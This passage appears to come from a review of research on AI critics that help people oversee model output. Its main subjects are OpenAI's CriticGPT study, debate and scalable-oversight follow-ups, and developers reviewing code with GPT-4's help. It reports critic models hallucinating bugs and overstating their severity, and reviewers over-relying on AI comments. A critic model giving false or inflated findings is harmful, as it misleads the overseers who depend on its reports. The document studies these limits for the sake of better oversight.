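Two years after Saunders and colleagues' study, McAleese and colleagues, also at OpenAI, had contractors review short Python programs written by ChatGPT. Some worked alone, and some started from the comments of a critic model called CriticGPT. Other contractors then rated these critiques alongside CriticGPT's own, which made it possible to test whether the reviewers added anything to the critic's work. Saunders and colleagues could not test this because they did not score their critic's suggestions without a reviewer in between.

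A critique in this study consists of quoted passages from the program, each with a comment. In one example, a user wanted a function that opens files only from a directory named "/safedir", and ChatGPT's program checked whether the file's path started with those characters. CriticGPT quoted that line and pointed out a real security hole, which was that paths in a similarly named directory such as "/safedir2" would also pass the check. It also objected that the program opened files only for reading and that its error messages might reveal internal details. According to the researchers, it overstated how serious these other issues were.

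The results are for a critic of the GPT-4 generation. In *Finding GPT‑4’s mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024), OpenAI planned to build such critics into the labelling of training data. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (2025), judged CriticGPT unsuitable for practical deployment, and OpenAI's newer AI reviewers can read and run a whole codebase.

### Training the critic on inserted bugs

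The 2022 critic imitated critiques that people had written. CriticGPT learned by RLHF instead, mostly on programs that someone had deliberately broken.

Contractors took programs written by ChatGPT, edited each one to introduce a subtle bug, and described the bug as if they had found it in a code review. For example, a contractor could change a function that should return several separate empty lists so that it returns the same list several times. Adding an item to one list would then add it to all of them. Contractors also tested each bug on an existing critic, and were supposed to keep it only if the critic missed it in at least one of three attempts. The researchers did not enforce this rule strictly, but it made the bugs noticeably subtler. They updated the critic twice along the way, so many of the later bugs were tested against an early version of CriticGPT.

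The same contractor then rated four critiques of the broken program, three written by models and one that was the contractor's own description of the bug. The researchers trained a reward model to predict the overall ratings, then used reinforcement learning to train the critic to write critiques that the reward model scored highly.

As with the planted flaws in the summaries, a rater who knows the bug can judge critiques more easily and can tell when every critique has missed the main problem. Critics trained only on unaltered programs did much worse in automated tests. The researchers suspected that raters had disagreed too often about these programs for the reward model to learn well.

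By a rough extrapolation from smaller models, ChatGPT without the critic's training would have needed about 30 times as much computation in its initial training to miss as few inserted bugs as the critic.

### Choosing how much to report

Reinforcement learning also made the critic cautious. It made fewer false claims than ChatGPT but left out more real problems, and on naturally occurring bugs it could be less comprehensive than ChatGPT. McAleese and colleagues therefore added a search that runs each time the critic reviews a program. The search forces the critic to quote passages and comment on them, producing 28 samples per program, and selects the critique with the highest value of

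$$\text{score} = r + w h.$$

Here $r$ is the reward model's score, $h$ is the number of highlighted passages and $w$ is a weight that the researchers choose. Suppose a short critique has two highlights and a reward of 1.0, and a long one has five highlights and a reward of 0.4. With $w = 0.1$, the short critique scores higher, 1.2 to 0.9. With $w = 0.3$, the long one scores higher, 1.9 to 1.6. A larger weight therefore leads to longer critiques, which usually contain more false claims and nitpicks.

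The researchers tried four weights. For their main results they used a middle one, which gave about four highlights per critique. They did not know which setting would produce the best training data.

### Who wrote the critiques and who rated them

The unassisted contractors came from the pool that OpenAI used to train ChatGPT. They reported a median of five years' experience with Python. They could run the code, consult reference manuals and decline tasks, although they declined only 4% of them. They spent a median of about fifty minutes on each program. McAleese and colleagues think some people could surely outperform the models, but they wanted a control that represented the people whose judgements OpenAI was using.

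In the assisted condition, contractors opened a form that already contained CriticGPT's comments. They could keep, edit or delete these and add their own. In the model-alone condition, raters received CriticGPT's critique unedited.

The raters came from the same pool. They did not know who or what had written a critique, and nobody rated their own. Each rater saw four critiques of a program side by side and answered questions about each on a scale from 1 to 7:

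- whether it pointed out the known bug
- whether it missed any clear and severe problem
- whether it contained at least one nitpick
- whether it contained at least one "fake problem", the form's term for a hallucinated bug
- how concise it was
- how good it was overall compared with the other three

The researchers asked raters to give higher overall ratings to critiques that were accurate, comprehensive, concise and free of nitpicks. People rate more consistently within one comparison than across many, so the researchers turned the scores into win rates. If one critique scores 5 and another scores 4, the first wins, however strict the rater is. A tie counts as half a win for each.

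Raters also saw a description of the known bug, which improved their agreement. Two raters often disagreed about which critique was better when they reviewed ordinary low-rated programs without such a description, but they agreed much more often on programs with an inserted bug and a description of it. Because the description covers only the known bug, a critique that mentions only that bug may still pass as comprehensive when the program has a second serious bug that nobody has noticed.

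The ratings for hallucinated bugs are probably less reliable than those for the known bug. To recognise a false claim about a Python library, a rater has to know or look up how the library works, and the contractors sometimes lacked that knowledge. CriticGPT had also learned from ratings by this pool of contractors, so if they tended to believe a certain kind of false claim, training would not have discouraged it. The true rate of hallucinated bugs could therefore be higher than the measured one, especially for the critic.

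### Where the bugs came from

McAleese and colleagues tested the critiques on two sets of programs with known bugs. One set, which they had held back from training, contained inserted bugs. These were harder for people to find than the natural bugs and more severe on average. When choosing them, contractors preferred bugs that a critic sometimes missed, which put the critic at a disadvantage.

CriticGPT had trained mostly on inserted bugs. The version without the search did better relative to ChatGPT on inserted bugs than on natural ones, and it had learned to leave out some types of error that contractors rarely inserted. But this training cannot fully explain why the critics beat people on inserted bugs, because ChatGPT did not have it and still caught many more of those bugs than the contractors did.

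The other set contained ChatGPT's own mistakes. A program qualified if the person who first rated it for training had given it a low score and described a clear problem. Somebody had therefore already found every bug in this set, which favours the unassisted contractors.

The next contractor may still miss a bug that the original rater noticed. Suppose 100 programs each have a bug that any given contractor has a 30% chance of noticing. About 30 of them enter the set because the original rater noticed the bug, and the next contractor will miss about 21 of those. That leaves room for a critic to help, but bugs that people almost never notice will rarely enter the set. To look for bugs that people had missed, the researchers ran a separate check on answers that a first rater had called flawless.

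Both sets contain only faulty programs, so neither can show how often a critic leads reviewers to reject a correct one. The summarization study had the same limitation.

### Results for each condition

Contractors with CriticGPT's help wrote comprehensive critiques far more often than contractors alone, on both sets of bugs. They did not do so more often than CriticGPT alone. The assisted contractors' critiques contained hallucinated bugs and nitpicks more often than those by unassisted contractors, but less often than CriticGPT's own.

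The last column of the table shows the overall preferences on the natural bugs. The ranges are 69% intervals, or about one standard error either way.

| Condition | Comprehensive critiques | Hallucinated bugs and nitpicks | Preferred to contractors alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contractors alone | Far fewer than with help | Fewest | – |
| Contractors with CriticGPT | No more than CriticGPT alone | Between the other two | 60.4% (58.0–62.8) |
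| CriticGPT alone | Far more than contractors alone | More than with a contractor | 62.8% (60.5–65.1) |

OpenAI summed up the 60.4% by saying that people with help from CriticGPT "outperform those without help 60% of the time", but the researchers measured how often another contractor preferred the assisted critique. Chance alone would give 50%, so 60.4% is a moderate advantage. We would expect this result if help produced a clearly better critique for about one program in five and made no difference to the others. A 95% interval would run from about 56% to 65%, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

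Raters' preferences also depend on style, which McAleese and colleagues warn can make models look better than they are. CriticGPT's training had also rewarded it for writing what this pool of raters liked. The finding that CriticGPT's help made critiques more comprehensive is therefore better evidence of its value than the 60.4% preference rate.

CriticGPT's lead over unassisted contractors was much larger on the inserted bugs, where raters preferred its critiques more than 80% of the time. After reviewing the contractors' critiques, the researchers attributed most of the gap to a combination of three causes. The largest was that contractors made fewer comments without help, followed by gaps in their knowledge, such as of particular libraries, and then the difficulty of the bugs.

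If contractors did worse partly because they wrote less, telling them to keep listing problems might have closed some of the gap without a critic. They may also have noticed some problems that they didn't think were worth writing down. But such an instruction may not make up for gaps in knowledge, because a person who has never used a library may not recognise its misuse however long they look.

CriticGPT could also describe flaws that another model failed to detect. McAleese and colleagues trained classifiers to tell whether someone had tampered with a program. In the tenth of cases where the largest classifier was most confidently wrong, critics still caught the inserted bug about 54% of the time. In the summarization study, by contrast, the model was better at scoring a summary as flawed than at writing a critique that revealed the flaw.

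### How to count false claims

Raters recorded whether a critique had at least one hallucinated bug, not how many it had. Critiques with more comments do worse on this measure even if each comment is just as accurate. If each comment independently has a 10% chance of being false, a critique with four comments has a $1 - 0.9^4 \approx 34\%$ chance of containing a false claim, compared with 10% for a critique with one comment. Some of the difference between CriticGPT and the unassisted contractors may therefore be due to how many comments each made.

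The measure can also miss some of the false claims that assisted contractors removed. If CriticGPT makes two false claims about a program and the contractor deletes only one, the critique still counts as containing a hallucinated bug.

Still, the comparison with unassisted contractors shows that CriticGPT's help led people to submit critiques with false claims more often. OpenAI also acknowledged that trainers sometimes made labelling mistakes after seeing a hallucinated bug, though it did not say how often. In the setup described here, a false comment that a contractor fails to spot stays in the critique and becomes part of the human judgement.

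### Did the contractors improve on the critic?

The published preference rates compare each condition with unassisted contractors. They do not include a direct comparison between the human-model team and CriticGPT, but the Elo formula gives an estimate. Elo ratings, best known from chess, assign a number to each competitor so that the difference between two numbers predicts who will win. The researchers used them to summarise the raters' preferences. If critiques from sources A and B have ratings $R_A$ and $R_B$, the probability that a rater prefers A's is

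$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}}.$$

Working backwards from a win rate $p$ gives a difference of $400 \log_{10}\frac{p}{1-p}$ points. CriticGPT's 62.8% puts it about 91 points above the unassisted contractors, and the team's 60.4% puts it about 73 points above them. The team is then 18 points below CriticGPT, so its chance of winning a direct comparison is

$$\frac{1}{1 + 10^{18/400}} \approx 0.47.$$

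This 47% is inferred from the two published rates. Treating them as independent gives a 95% interval from about 41% to 54%, so the team could be slightly better than the critic or somewhat worse. The formula also assumes that a single number captures the quality of each source's critiques, which is doubtful here because the team's critique is an edited copy of the critic's. If the contractor only deleted a false comment, a rater who sees both versions will probably prefer the edited one, even though both might beat an unassisted critique equally often. A direct comparison could therefore favour the team more than the formula predicts.

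Raters preferred CriticGPT to ChatGPT 62.7% of the time on natural bugs, almost exactly as often as they preferred CriticGPT to the unassisted contractors. By the same calculation, ChatGPT and the contractors should be about even, with a standard error of about four points. Simply prompting a general model of that period seems to have given no overall advantage over a contractor on bugs that a person had already found once.

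McAleese and colleagues nevertheless claim that the team achieved something the critic could not achieve alone. Their evidence is a plot of comprehensiveness against the avoidance of hallucinated bugs and nitpicks, for the natural bugs. Changing the weight $w$ moves the critic along a curve on this plot, because shorter critiques contain fewer false claims but leave more out. The team lies beyond this curve, meaning that for the same comprehensiveness, it made fewer false claims and nitpicks than the critic did at any tested setting.

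This is a stronger comparison than showing that the team made fewer false claims than the critic at one setting, since the critic could have done that just by writing less. Using CriticGPT's critiques for half the programs and the unassisted contractors' critiques for the rest would also give an intermediate rate of false claims, but comprehensiveness would be only about halfway between the two, whereas the teams came close to the critic.

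Jain and colleagues read the study less favourably. They say CriticGPT outperformed individual people but could not help the human-AI team exceed the AI's own performance. That is correct for comprehensiveness and fits the 47% estimate for overall preference, but it leaves out the reduction in false claims, the benefit McAleese and colleagues emphasise.

Whether this counts as complementary performance depends on how harmful a false claim is. Suppose, with invented numbers, that CriticGPT writes comprehensive critiques of 60 programs in 100 and makes a false claim about 40, while the team manages 58 and 25. The team writes two fewer comprehensive critiques and 15 fewer with false claims, so it is the better choice unless failing to write a comprehensive critique is more than seven and a half times as harmful as including a false claim. In any such case, the answer depends on what the developer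 will do with the critiques.

Raters were told to consider both comprehensiveness and accuracy, so if the team was about as comprehensive as the critic and more accurate, they should have rated it higher overall. The inferred 47% does not show that they did. The estimate may be too noisy to show a small advantage. Raters may also have missed many false claims, or cared more about the real problems in a critique than about the false ones. The evidence for the team's advantage over the critic is therefore limited to one trade-off on one set of bugs, while the team was more comprehensive than unassisted contractors on both sets.

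The plot also doesn't show that a person was needed to remove false claims, because the study had no condition in which a second model checked CriticGPT's comments and deleted the doubtful ones. If a second model had worked as well, a developer could have had the same benefit without paying a contractor.

### Starting from a completed form

Contractors in the CriticGPT study started with the critic's comments already in the form and had to remove any they didn't want, whereas reviewers in the summarization study had to click on a suggestion to add it to their list. A contractor who changed nothing would have submitted CriticGPT's critique word for word. The team would then have matched the critic on every measure and beaten the unassisted contractors in comprehensiveness without any contribution from the human.

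The contractors deleted the critic's comments about as often as they left them unchanged. They edited the wording less often and seldom added comments. They mainly filtered the critic's output, which is consistent with the team making fewer false claims than the critic alone without being more comprehensive. They may have added little because the critic had left little for them to find, or because the completed form discouraged them from looking.

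In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) tested how the effort of correcting a suggestion affects people who review AI output. Their 2,784 participants checked suggested figures for carbon dioxide emissions against tables in company reports. Some had to enter the right figure whenever they flagged a suggestion as wrong. These participants made fewer corrections and accepted more wrong suggestions. Paying for accuracy had no consistent effect. Attitudes to AI predicted performance better than anything else measured, and participants sceptical of AI caught errors more reliably.

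In CriticGPT's form, deleting a comment took little effort, while adding one meant finding and explaining a problem. One would expect this pattern of many deletions and few additions from Beck and colleagues' findings. However, their task was much simpler than code review, and all their participants saw suggestions, so they did not measure what people would have done with a blank form. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) similarly reports that a language model's suggestions swayed crowdworkers on a deliberately ambiguous task. It leaves open whether specialists would be less easily swayed, and contractors with five years of Python may fall somewhere between crowdworkers and specialists.

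The contractors could have written their own critiques before seeing CriticGPT's comments. This would have separated the problems they found themselves from those they accepted from CriticGPT, although it would probably have taken them longer. Jain and colleagues cite earlier research in which making people decide before they saw an AI's advice reduced over-reliance.

### How long did the assisted reviews take?

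McAleese and colleagues report that contractors took about fifty minutes to write a critique, but they give no separate time for the assisted contractors and report no time limit. They also do not explain how they chose which contractors would have help. The unassisted group is therefore not a time-matched control, and readers cannot calculate from the published results how much labour each team's critique took.

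The model-alone condition reduces the concern that the teams did better only because assisted contractors spent more time. CriticGPT alone wrote far more comprehensive critiques than the unassisted contractors did, so extra human time is not needed to explain why the teams' critiques were more comprehensive too. Extra time could still explain why the teams made fewer false claims than CriticGPT alone, because deciding whether a reported bug is real may mean running the program or reading a manual. The same reduction in false claims would be a smaller benefit if this checking took an hour rather than twenty minutes.

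The unassisted contractors were not very rushed. Programs in the training data averaged about 300 to 400 tokens, or perhaps 30 to 40 lines, and the test programs came from the same source, so fifty minutes allowed more than a minute per line. Reviewers in the summarization study had only about enough time to read the text once. More time alone would probably have helped the code reviewers less than the summarization reviewers, unless the code reviewers had used it to write down more of what they noticed.

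For a developer choosing between the team and the critic alone, the team's main drawback is the reviewers' time, which is not reported for assisted reviews. If an assisted review also took fifty minutes, 100 programs would need about 83 hours of skilled work. The resulting critiques would contain fewer false claims than the critic's but would be no more comprehensive. McAleese and colleagues note a shortage of long-term studies that track contractors' productivity alongside the quality of the trained model. They imposed a time limit in a separate test, where contractors had to choose the correct solution to competition programming problems.

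## Two harder tests of CriticGPT: a second human, and a time limit with known answers

Every program in the main CriticGPT comparisons had a known bug, and contractors judged the quality of the critiques. McAleese and colleagues also ran two smaller tests. One checked whether critiques could expose flaws that a first human reviewer had missed, and the other measured whether critiques helped people pick the correct program out of two.

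### Answers that one person had called flawless

The first test used answers from ChatGPT's training data that a human annotator had rated "flawless". Most were not code, although CriticGPT had trained on code. CriticGPT wrote one critique of each answer, without the search that lengthened its critiques in the main experiments. If the critique reported a problem, a contractor reviewed the answer while able to see the critique. In 24% of these reviews, the contractor said the critique had found a problem that substantially lowered the answer's rating.

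As a control, McAleese and colleagues ran a separate replication in which a second contractor rated "flawless" answers without critiques. Only 6% of these answers received a similarly poor rating.

That leaves a gap of 18 percentage points. It is unlikely to be due to chance in a small sample of assisted reviews, since the researchers say they found hundreds of errors this way, which at a rate of 24% implies at least about 800 reviews. But the critiques may not explain the whole gap.

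### Two percentages with different denominators

The 24% is a share of the answers that the critic flagged, while the 6% appears, from the paper's description, to be a share of "flawless" answers in general. McAleese and colleagues do not report how often the critic flagged an answer, and the comparison depends heavily on that rate.

If unassisted second reviewers read all of a set of 1,000 "flawless" answers, they would mark down 6%, or 60. Assisted reviewers would read only the flagged answers and mark down 24% of those. The table compares the totals for different numbers of flagged answers.

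| Answers the critic flags | Marked down in assisted review | Marked down in unassisted review | Ratio of totals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 24 | 60 | 0.4 |
| 250 | 60 | 60 | 1 |
| 500 | 120 | 60 | 2 |
| 1,000 | 240 | 60 | 4 |

The assisted reviewers find four times as many poor answers only if the critic flags everything. If it flags fewer than a quarter of the answers, they find fewer poor ones than the unassisted reviewers do.

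With 250 flags, both groups find 60 poor answers, but the assisted group reads a quarter as many answers. This fourfold yield per review helps a developer who can't have everything checked twice, provided that the assisted reviews don't take much longer. McAleese and colleagues could raise the yield further by starting with the critiques that their reward model scored highest, which also contained fewer hallucinated problems.

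This benefit could come entirely from choosing which answers to review. Continuing the example with 250 flags, suppose unassisted reviewers would have marked down 40 of the flagged answers (16%) and 20 of the other 750, still 60 in all. Reading the critiques would then have raised the rate for flagged answers from 16% to 24%, an increase of half rather than fourfold. To measure that increase, the researchers would have needed unassisted reviewers for the same flagged answers.

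The test also doesn't show how many flaws the critic missed, because nobody followed up the answers in which it found nothing wrong. Rechecking only the cases where a new judge disagrees with the old label is called discrepant analysis. Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026) explain in *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* that this overstates the new judge's accuracy, because labels can change only in that judge's favour. In their own study of AI code reviewers, they instead rechecked all 90 labels. Eleven changed, eight from wrong to correct and three from correct to wrong.

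### Being told that there is a problem

Contractors may also have rated some answers lower simply because they read in a critique that something was wrong. They had no description of a known flaw to check the critique against, and many of the supposed problems may have been in subjects they didn't know well.

The reviewers did not accept everything, since in 76% of the reviews they reported no problem serious enough to lower the rating substantially. But if suggestion alone had led them to report such a problem in even one review in ten, it would account for more than half of the 18-point gap.

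In a very small trial in *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026), four people rated a research paper with the help of the same AI-written critique. They gave it 5, 5, 5 and 6, while its original reviewers had given it 3, 6, 6 and 8. Four ratings are too few to show that the critique made the ratings more alike, but if a shared critique does have that effect, agreement among the people who used it is poor evidence that the critique is right. Beck and colleagues warn that, in annotation generally, agreement between annotators who have seen the same suggestion can overstate the quality of their work.

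A later study, *AI-Assisted Teams Outperform AI-Led Teams but Not Human-Only Teams* (Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues, 2026), included a proper human-only group for a different task, checking whether published social science holds up. Help from general-purpose language models, which had not been trained as critics, gave teams no measurable advantage, and teams with this help tended to detect fewer major errors than human-only teams. Someone who looked only at the errors the assisted teams caught might have credited the AI with them.

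### Choosing between two programs in twenty minutes

The second test avoided most of these issues. McAleese and colleagues took difficult programming problems from a dataset similar to Code Contests, which collects competition problems with test suites. For each problem, they found one solution that passed the tests and one that failed. Contractors from the usual pool had 20 minutes to decide which was correct, without being able to run the code. The critic wrote one critique of each solution.

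In this test, the score is how often people choose the right program, and guessing gets 50%. It doesn't depend on another contractor's opinion of the critique, so a persuasive style helps only if it leads to the right choice. False criticisms lower the score, because a contractor who believes in an invented bug in the good program will choose the bad one. Everyone has the same 20-minute limit, so the unassisted group is a time-matched control.

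The known answers are only as reliable as the tests. Shen and colleagues report that stronger tests rejected 18.6% of the AI-written code changes that had passed the original tests in SWE-bench Verified, a widely used benchmark. If the passing program were also wrong in one pair out of ten, contractors could do little better than guess on those pairs, and any benefit from critiques would look about a tenth smaller than it was. Such errors would make a difference between the two groups harder to detect but would not favour either group.

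The critiques helped only slightly, and the difference was not statistically significant. The researchers called their results "broadly negative". OpenAI's abandoned comparison task for summaries had produced similar results, though it had no known answers.

A small, non-significant measured gain doesn't rule out a useful true gain. In a hypothetical experiment where each group made 200 choices and got about 60% right, the 95% interval for the difference would extend about ten points either side of the estimate. The experiment would usually miss a true gain of five points.

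The ban on running code may also have made the critiques less useful. If a critique says that a program fails when the input list is empty, a contractor who can run the program can check this in a minute. Otherwise, the contractor has to trace the program by hand, and two critiques may contain several such claims. Contractors in the main experiment could run code, and their programs were probably easier.

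### Many attempts at a solution, one at a critique

McAleese and colleagues suspected that the main cause was a mismatch in computation between generating solutions and critiquing them. If ChatGPT could solve a problem reliably, contractors could usually tell the good solution from the bad one within any reasonable time limit. The researchers therefore needed harder problems, which took many samples to yield even one passing solution. For example, a problem that the model solves 1% of the time takes 100 samples on average. They then identified the passing solution with a test suite, which contains information the model doesn't have. The critic had no test suite and only one attempt at each program.

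This helps to explain why critics did so well on inserted bugs and so poorly here. Contractors usually insert bugs into programs that a model wrote without much trouble, so a similar model has a fair chance of working out what the program should do. On a problem that the model almost never solves, the model may be unable to work out what a correct solution looks like. Such problems are closer to the situation scalable oversight is meant for.

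One remedy is to spend more on the critic. If each critique has a 5% chance of identifying the real bug, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of $n$ critiques does so is

$$1 - (1 - 0.05)^n,$$

which is about 92% for 50 critiques. But if half of them also contain a false claim, the contractor has some 25 false claims to rule out in 20 minutes. The extra computation therefore has to go into sorting the critiques as well as writing them. McAleese and colleagues did little to test this, and the critic they used was an early one, the size of GPT-4, and again worked without the search. They thought that the test could show an effect with better critics, because people's accuracy fell sharply as the problems got harder, leaving plenty of room for help.

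### What later critics have changed

Nobody seems to have published a repeat of this test with human judges and a critic from 2025 or 2026. Later work has tested parts of the explanation, mostly without people.

More computation helps models find errors if they use it well. In *Hard2Verify* (2025), which tests whether models can find faulty steps in difficult mathematics, letting the open model gpt-oss-120B reason for longer raised its score from 61.5 to 74.6 out of 100. Sampling several quick judgements brought no such gain. In *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026) likewise found that the gains from repeated voting levelled off. They did better by having a model search each part of a solution for possible errors and then check each one separately. On one set of competition problems, with both methods wrongly rejecting at most 5% of valid solutions,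 gpt-oss-120B caught 70% of the invalid ones this way and 38% by voting.

The evidence from code is less clear. Shen and colleagues had Claude models review code changes that passed a benchmark's tests but failed stricter ones. Claude Opus 5.5 accepted 67% of these wrong changes at its low effort setting and 45% at high, and no model at any setting accepted fewer than 45%. However, for 32 of the 55 wrong changes, the bug reports may not have required what the stricter tests checked. Without those cases, the advantage of high effort is no longer statistically supported. Two of the three researchers work for a company that makes a tool with an AI reviewer.

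Trębacz and colleagues found that a reviewer could catch many known serious bugs with a small fraction of the computation used to write the code. They measured this on bugs that an earlier AI reviewer had found and a person had confirmed, whereas McAleese and colleagues picked problems that their model could rarely solve. That difference may account for the apparent conflict with the explanation for the 2024 result. Even in the later study, giving the reviewer less computation hurt its performance more on model-written code than on human-written code.

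The original problems might no longer be hard for a critic. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) used an improved version of Code Contests, and an open model, Qwen3.5-122B, solved 74% of the problems when asked directly. A critic that can usually solve the problem needs extra attempts much less. A repeat of the test would then also need a model-alone condition, because the critic might choose between the two programs better than any contractor.

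Elasky and colleagues' experiment is the most similar to the paired-solution test, but the judge was a weaker model that assessed whether a single solution was correct. Adding a critic clearly improved the judge's verdicts on code for one of three pairs of models. In the other two pairs, the critic was no better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked the code less often once it had the critic's opinion. Either problem could make critiques useless to a human judge too. McAleese and colleagues attributed their result to the critic's inability to spot the bugs, so it doesn't show that contractors would have ignored a good critique.

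In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) gave people a similar test on factual claims. Participants chose between a true and a false statement about an unfamiliar technology, then chose again after reading a debate in which two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 each defended one statement. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. When only one copy argued, for a statement that might be true or false, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%. A second chance to answer therefore doesn't seem to help by itself, although misleading arguments could have cancelled out such a benefit. The study measured the gain against each person's own first answer, given before any research or reading, so the gain could be smaller against people who had the same time to look into the question without a debate.

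## Professional developers given no review, an AI review, or a perfect review

When a critic's help makes little difference, as in CriticGPT's test with competition problems, the critic may have missed the flaws or the reviewers may have made poor use of good comments. To help separate these explanations, Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, had developers review some programs from scratch, some starting from a review by GPT-4, and some starting from a review that covered every planted flaw.

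### Small programs with 48 planted flaws

The 29 participants had a median of ten years' programming experience, and all but one were working as professional developers. They reviewed small programs that need no specialist knowledge, such as a maze generator, a stopwatch and a to-do list. The six programs each had a Java and a Python version and ranged from 75 to 528 lines.

The researchers planted 48 flaws across the twelve versions, with one to seven in each. Most were weaknesses in how the code was written or documented, such as duplication or an outdated description, and didn't make the program give wrong results. The rest, 22% of the flaws in Java and 36% in Python, were functional defects. For example, one number converter used base 8 for hexadecimal numbers, which need base 16.

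The researchers asked each participant for three reviews, one in each condition and each of a different program. Not everyone finished, so they analysed 72 of the 96 completed reviews, chosen so that each condition had 24 reviews of the same programs. Only 18 of the 29 participants contributed all three, so comparisons between conditions involve partly the same people and partly different ones.

In the GPT-4 condition, participants opened the program with the model's comments already attached to the code. The researchers had obtained the comments with a one-sentence request for a detailed review. A comment stayed in the final review unless the participant deleted it, as with CriticGPT's pre-filled form.

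For the perfect review, the researchers wrote a correct comment on each planted flaw and had ChatGPT rephrase the comments in its own style. They told participants that a machine had generated the review.

### What the perfect review can measure

If a planted flaw is missing from a final review in the perfect-review condition, the participant must have removed the comment about it. The condition therefore shows how many correct comments developers keep when they are given a complete set. It also shows how much time the review adds when there are no planted flaws left to find. Participants didn't know the review was complete, though, so they had as much reason to keep searching as they would with any unfamiliar tool.

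The perfect review contained no false comments, so a participant who kept every comment without reading it would have scored 100%. This condition therefore can't show whether developers would have caught a mistaken comment. The perfect review was also shorter than GPT-4's, with four issues on average compared with 8.8, so differences between the two assisted conditions may partly reflect length.

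### More issues reported, but no more planted flaws found with GPT-4

The values in the table are averages per review unless marked otherwise. The number of added issues is the number in the final review minus the number kept.

| | Manual review | Starting from GPT-4's review | Starting from the perfect review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Issues in the starting review | – | 8.8 | 4.0 |
| Issues kept from it | – | 7.1 | 4.0 |
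| Issues in the final review | 7.7 | 11.8 | 9.6 |
| Issues the developer added (calculated) | 7.7 | 4.7 | 5.6 |
| Planted flaws found | 50% (median) | 50% (median) | Usually 100% |
| Different lines covered by all 24 reviews | 484 | 371 | 407 |
| Total minutes, mean (median) | 42 (37) | 56 (42) | 57 (50) |
| Confidence, from 1 to 5 | 3.5 | 3.7 | 3.8 |

Developers who started from GPT-4's review reported about four more issues than those who worked alone, a difference unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.011, Dunn's test corrected for multiple comparisons). Their reviews were also longer, averaging 28 sentences compared with 16, but they found no more of the planted flaws.

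To find out whether the additional issues mattered, two developers from outside the study rated severity from 1 (the author need not fix it) to 3 (it should block approval). The planted flaws averaged 2.2, other issues that people found without help averaged 1.8, and other issues from GPT-4 averaged 1.6. In one review comment that both raters rated low in severity, GPT-4 called a method's logic sound and suggested explaining it in code comments.

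Tufano and colleagues conclude that GPT-4's help led developers to report more low-severity issues but no more high-severity ones, meaning the planted flaws, which were significantly more severe than the others. The distinction is a matter of degree, since GPT-4's other issues had a median severity of 2, the same as those that people found themselves. Agreement between the two raters was modest, with a weighted kappa of 0.315, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect.

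With the perfect review, developers kept essentially all the comments and so reported nearly every planted flaw. They also added an average of 5.6 issues, all outside the planted set. Unassisted developers reported an average of 7.7 issues, of which roughly two were planted flaws and about 5.7 were not. On average, the perfect review supplied the planted flaws that developers would have missed without reducing the number of other problems they reported. A pre-filled review therefore doesn't always discourage people from searching, although the contractors in the CriticGPT study seldom added comments to theirs.

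### How much the high keep rate is worth

Tufano and colleagues report that developers kept 89% of the issues in GPT-4's reviews, and take this to mean that the developers considered most of the issues valid. The averages in the table imply 81%, although averaging the percentage kept in each review could give a higher figure.

In everyday work, people act on far fewer AI comments. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026) analysed 278,790 review conversations and found that developers adopted 16.6% of code suggestions from AI agents and 56.5% of those from people. *Impact of LLM-based review comment generation in practice* reports that reviewers at Mozilla accepted 8.1% of model-written comments and marked another 14.6% as useful tips. At the games company Ubisoft, reviewers accepted 7.2% and marked another 20.5% as useful tips. But at a company studied in *Automated Code Review In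 Practice* (2024), developers labelled 73.8% of automated comments as resolved.

These percentages measure different decisions. Leaving a comment in a practice review has no consequences, while adopting a suggestion changes code that somebody will have to maintain. Differences in form and stakes therefore likely explain some of the gap between 89% and 8%. None of the rates measures how many comments were correct.

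### Where the developers looked

Developers who started from GPT-4's review mostly commented on the lines it had flagged. Each of their reviews covered about as many lines as a manual one, but their reviews overlapped more with one another. Together, the 24 manual reviews covered 484 different lines, and the 24 that started from GPT-4's review covered 371. For the Java number converter, three manual reviews raised eight issues in places that only one of the three covered, while three assisted reviews raised three such issues.

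This matters most when several people review the same code. Two developers who start with the same AI review are more likely to report the same flaws than two who work alone. The AI review could therefore make their combined review worse even if it makes neither person's own review worse.

The line counts are suggestive but not conclusive. A comment can apply to a range of lines, so a few comments on long methods could account for much of the gap. The regression for lines covered tests whether the reviews differed in size, which they hardly did, and not how much they overlapped.

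The planted flaws give a second sign of narrowing. GPT-4's reviews named 42% of them on average, and unassisted developers typically found half. If developers had kept those comments and also found half of the flaws that GPT-4 missed, they would have reached

$$0.42 + 0.58 \times 0.50 = 0.71,$$

or 71%. They reached only 50%, which suggests that they found about one in seven of the flaws GPT-4 had missed. This mixes averages with medians and is therefore approximate.

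Tufano and colleagues think that seeing the AI's review biased the developers. Another possible explanation is that the flaws GPT-4 missed were also hard for people to find, so developers would have found few of them with or without the AI's review. If the unassisted developers found nearly half of these flaws, the AI's review probably drew attention away from them. Others could check this in the data the researchers have published.

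In an earlier experiment that Tufano and colleagues cite, 85 participants reviewed code with or without existing review comments on display. The comments helped them find specific types of bug they would otherwise have overlooked.

To keep the AI from steering the search, Tufano and colleagues recommend showing the automated review only after developers have submitted their own comments.

### Why the perfect review saved no time

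Software in the code editor recorded what participants did, so the times in the table don't rely on their memory. Manual reviews took 42 minutes on average, compared with 56 for reviews that started from GPT-4's and 57 for those that started from the perfect one. The medians are closer, especially for GPT-4's review, where a few long sessions raised the average.

Developers who had the perfect review spent an average of 17 minutes reading and writing comments, while those who wrote from scratch spent 12. That difference accounts for five of the 15 extra minutes. The group with the perfect review presumably spent the rest inspecting the code or running the program, which fits the researchers' explanation that people had to understand and check each comment. The time spent inspecting the code also varied more among developers in the assisted conditions, perhaps because some trusted the comments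 more than others.

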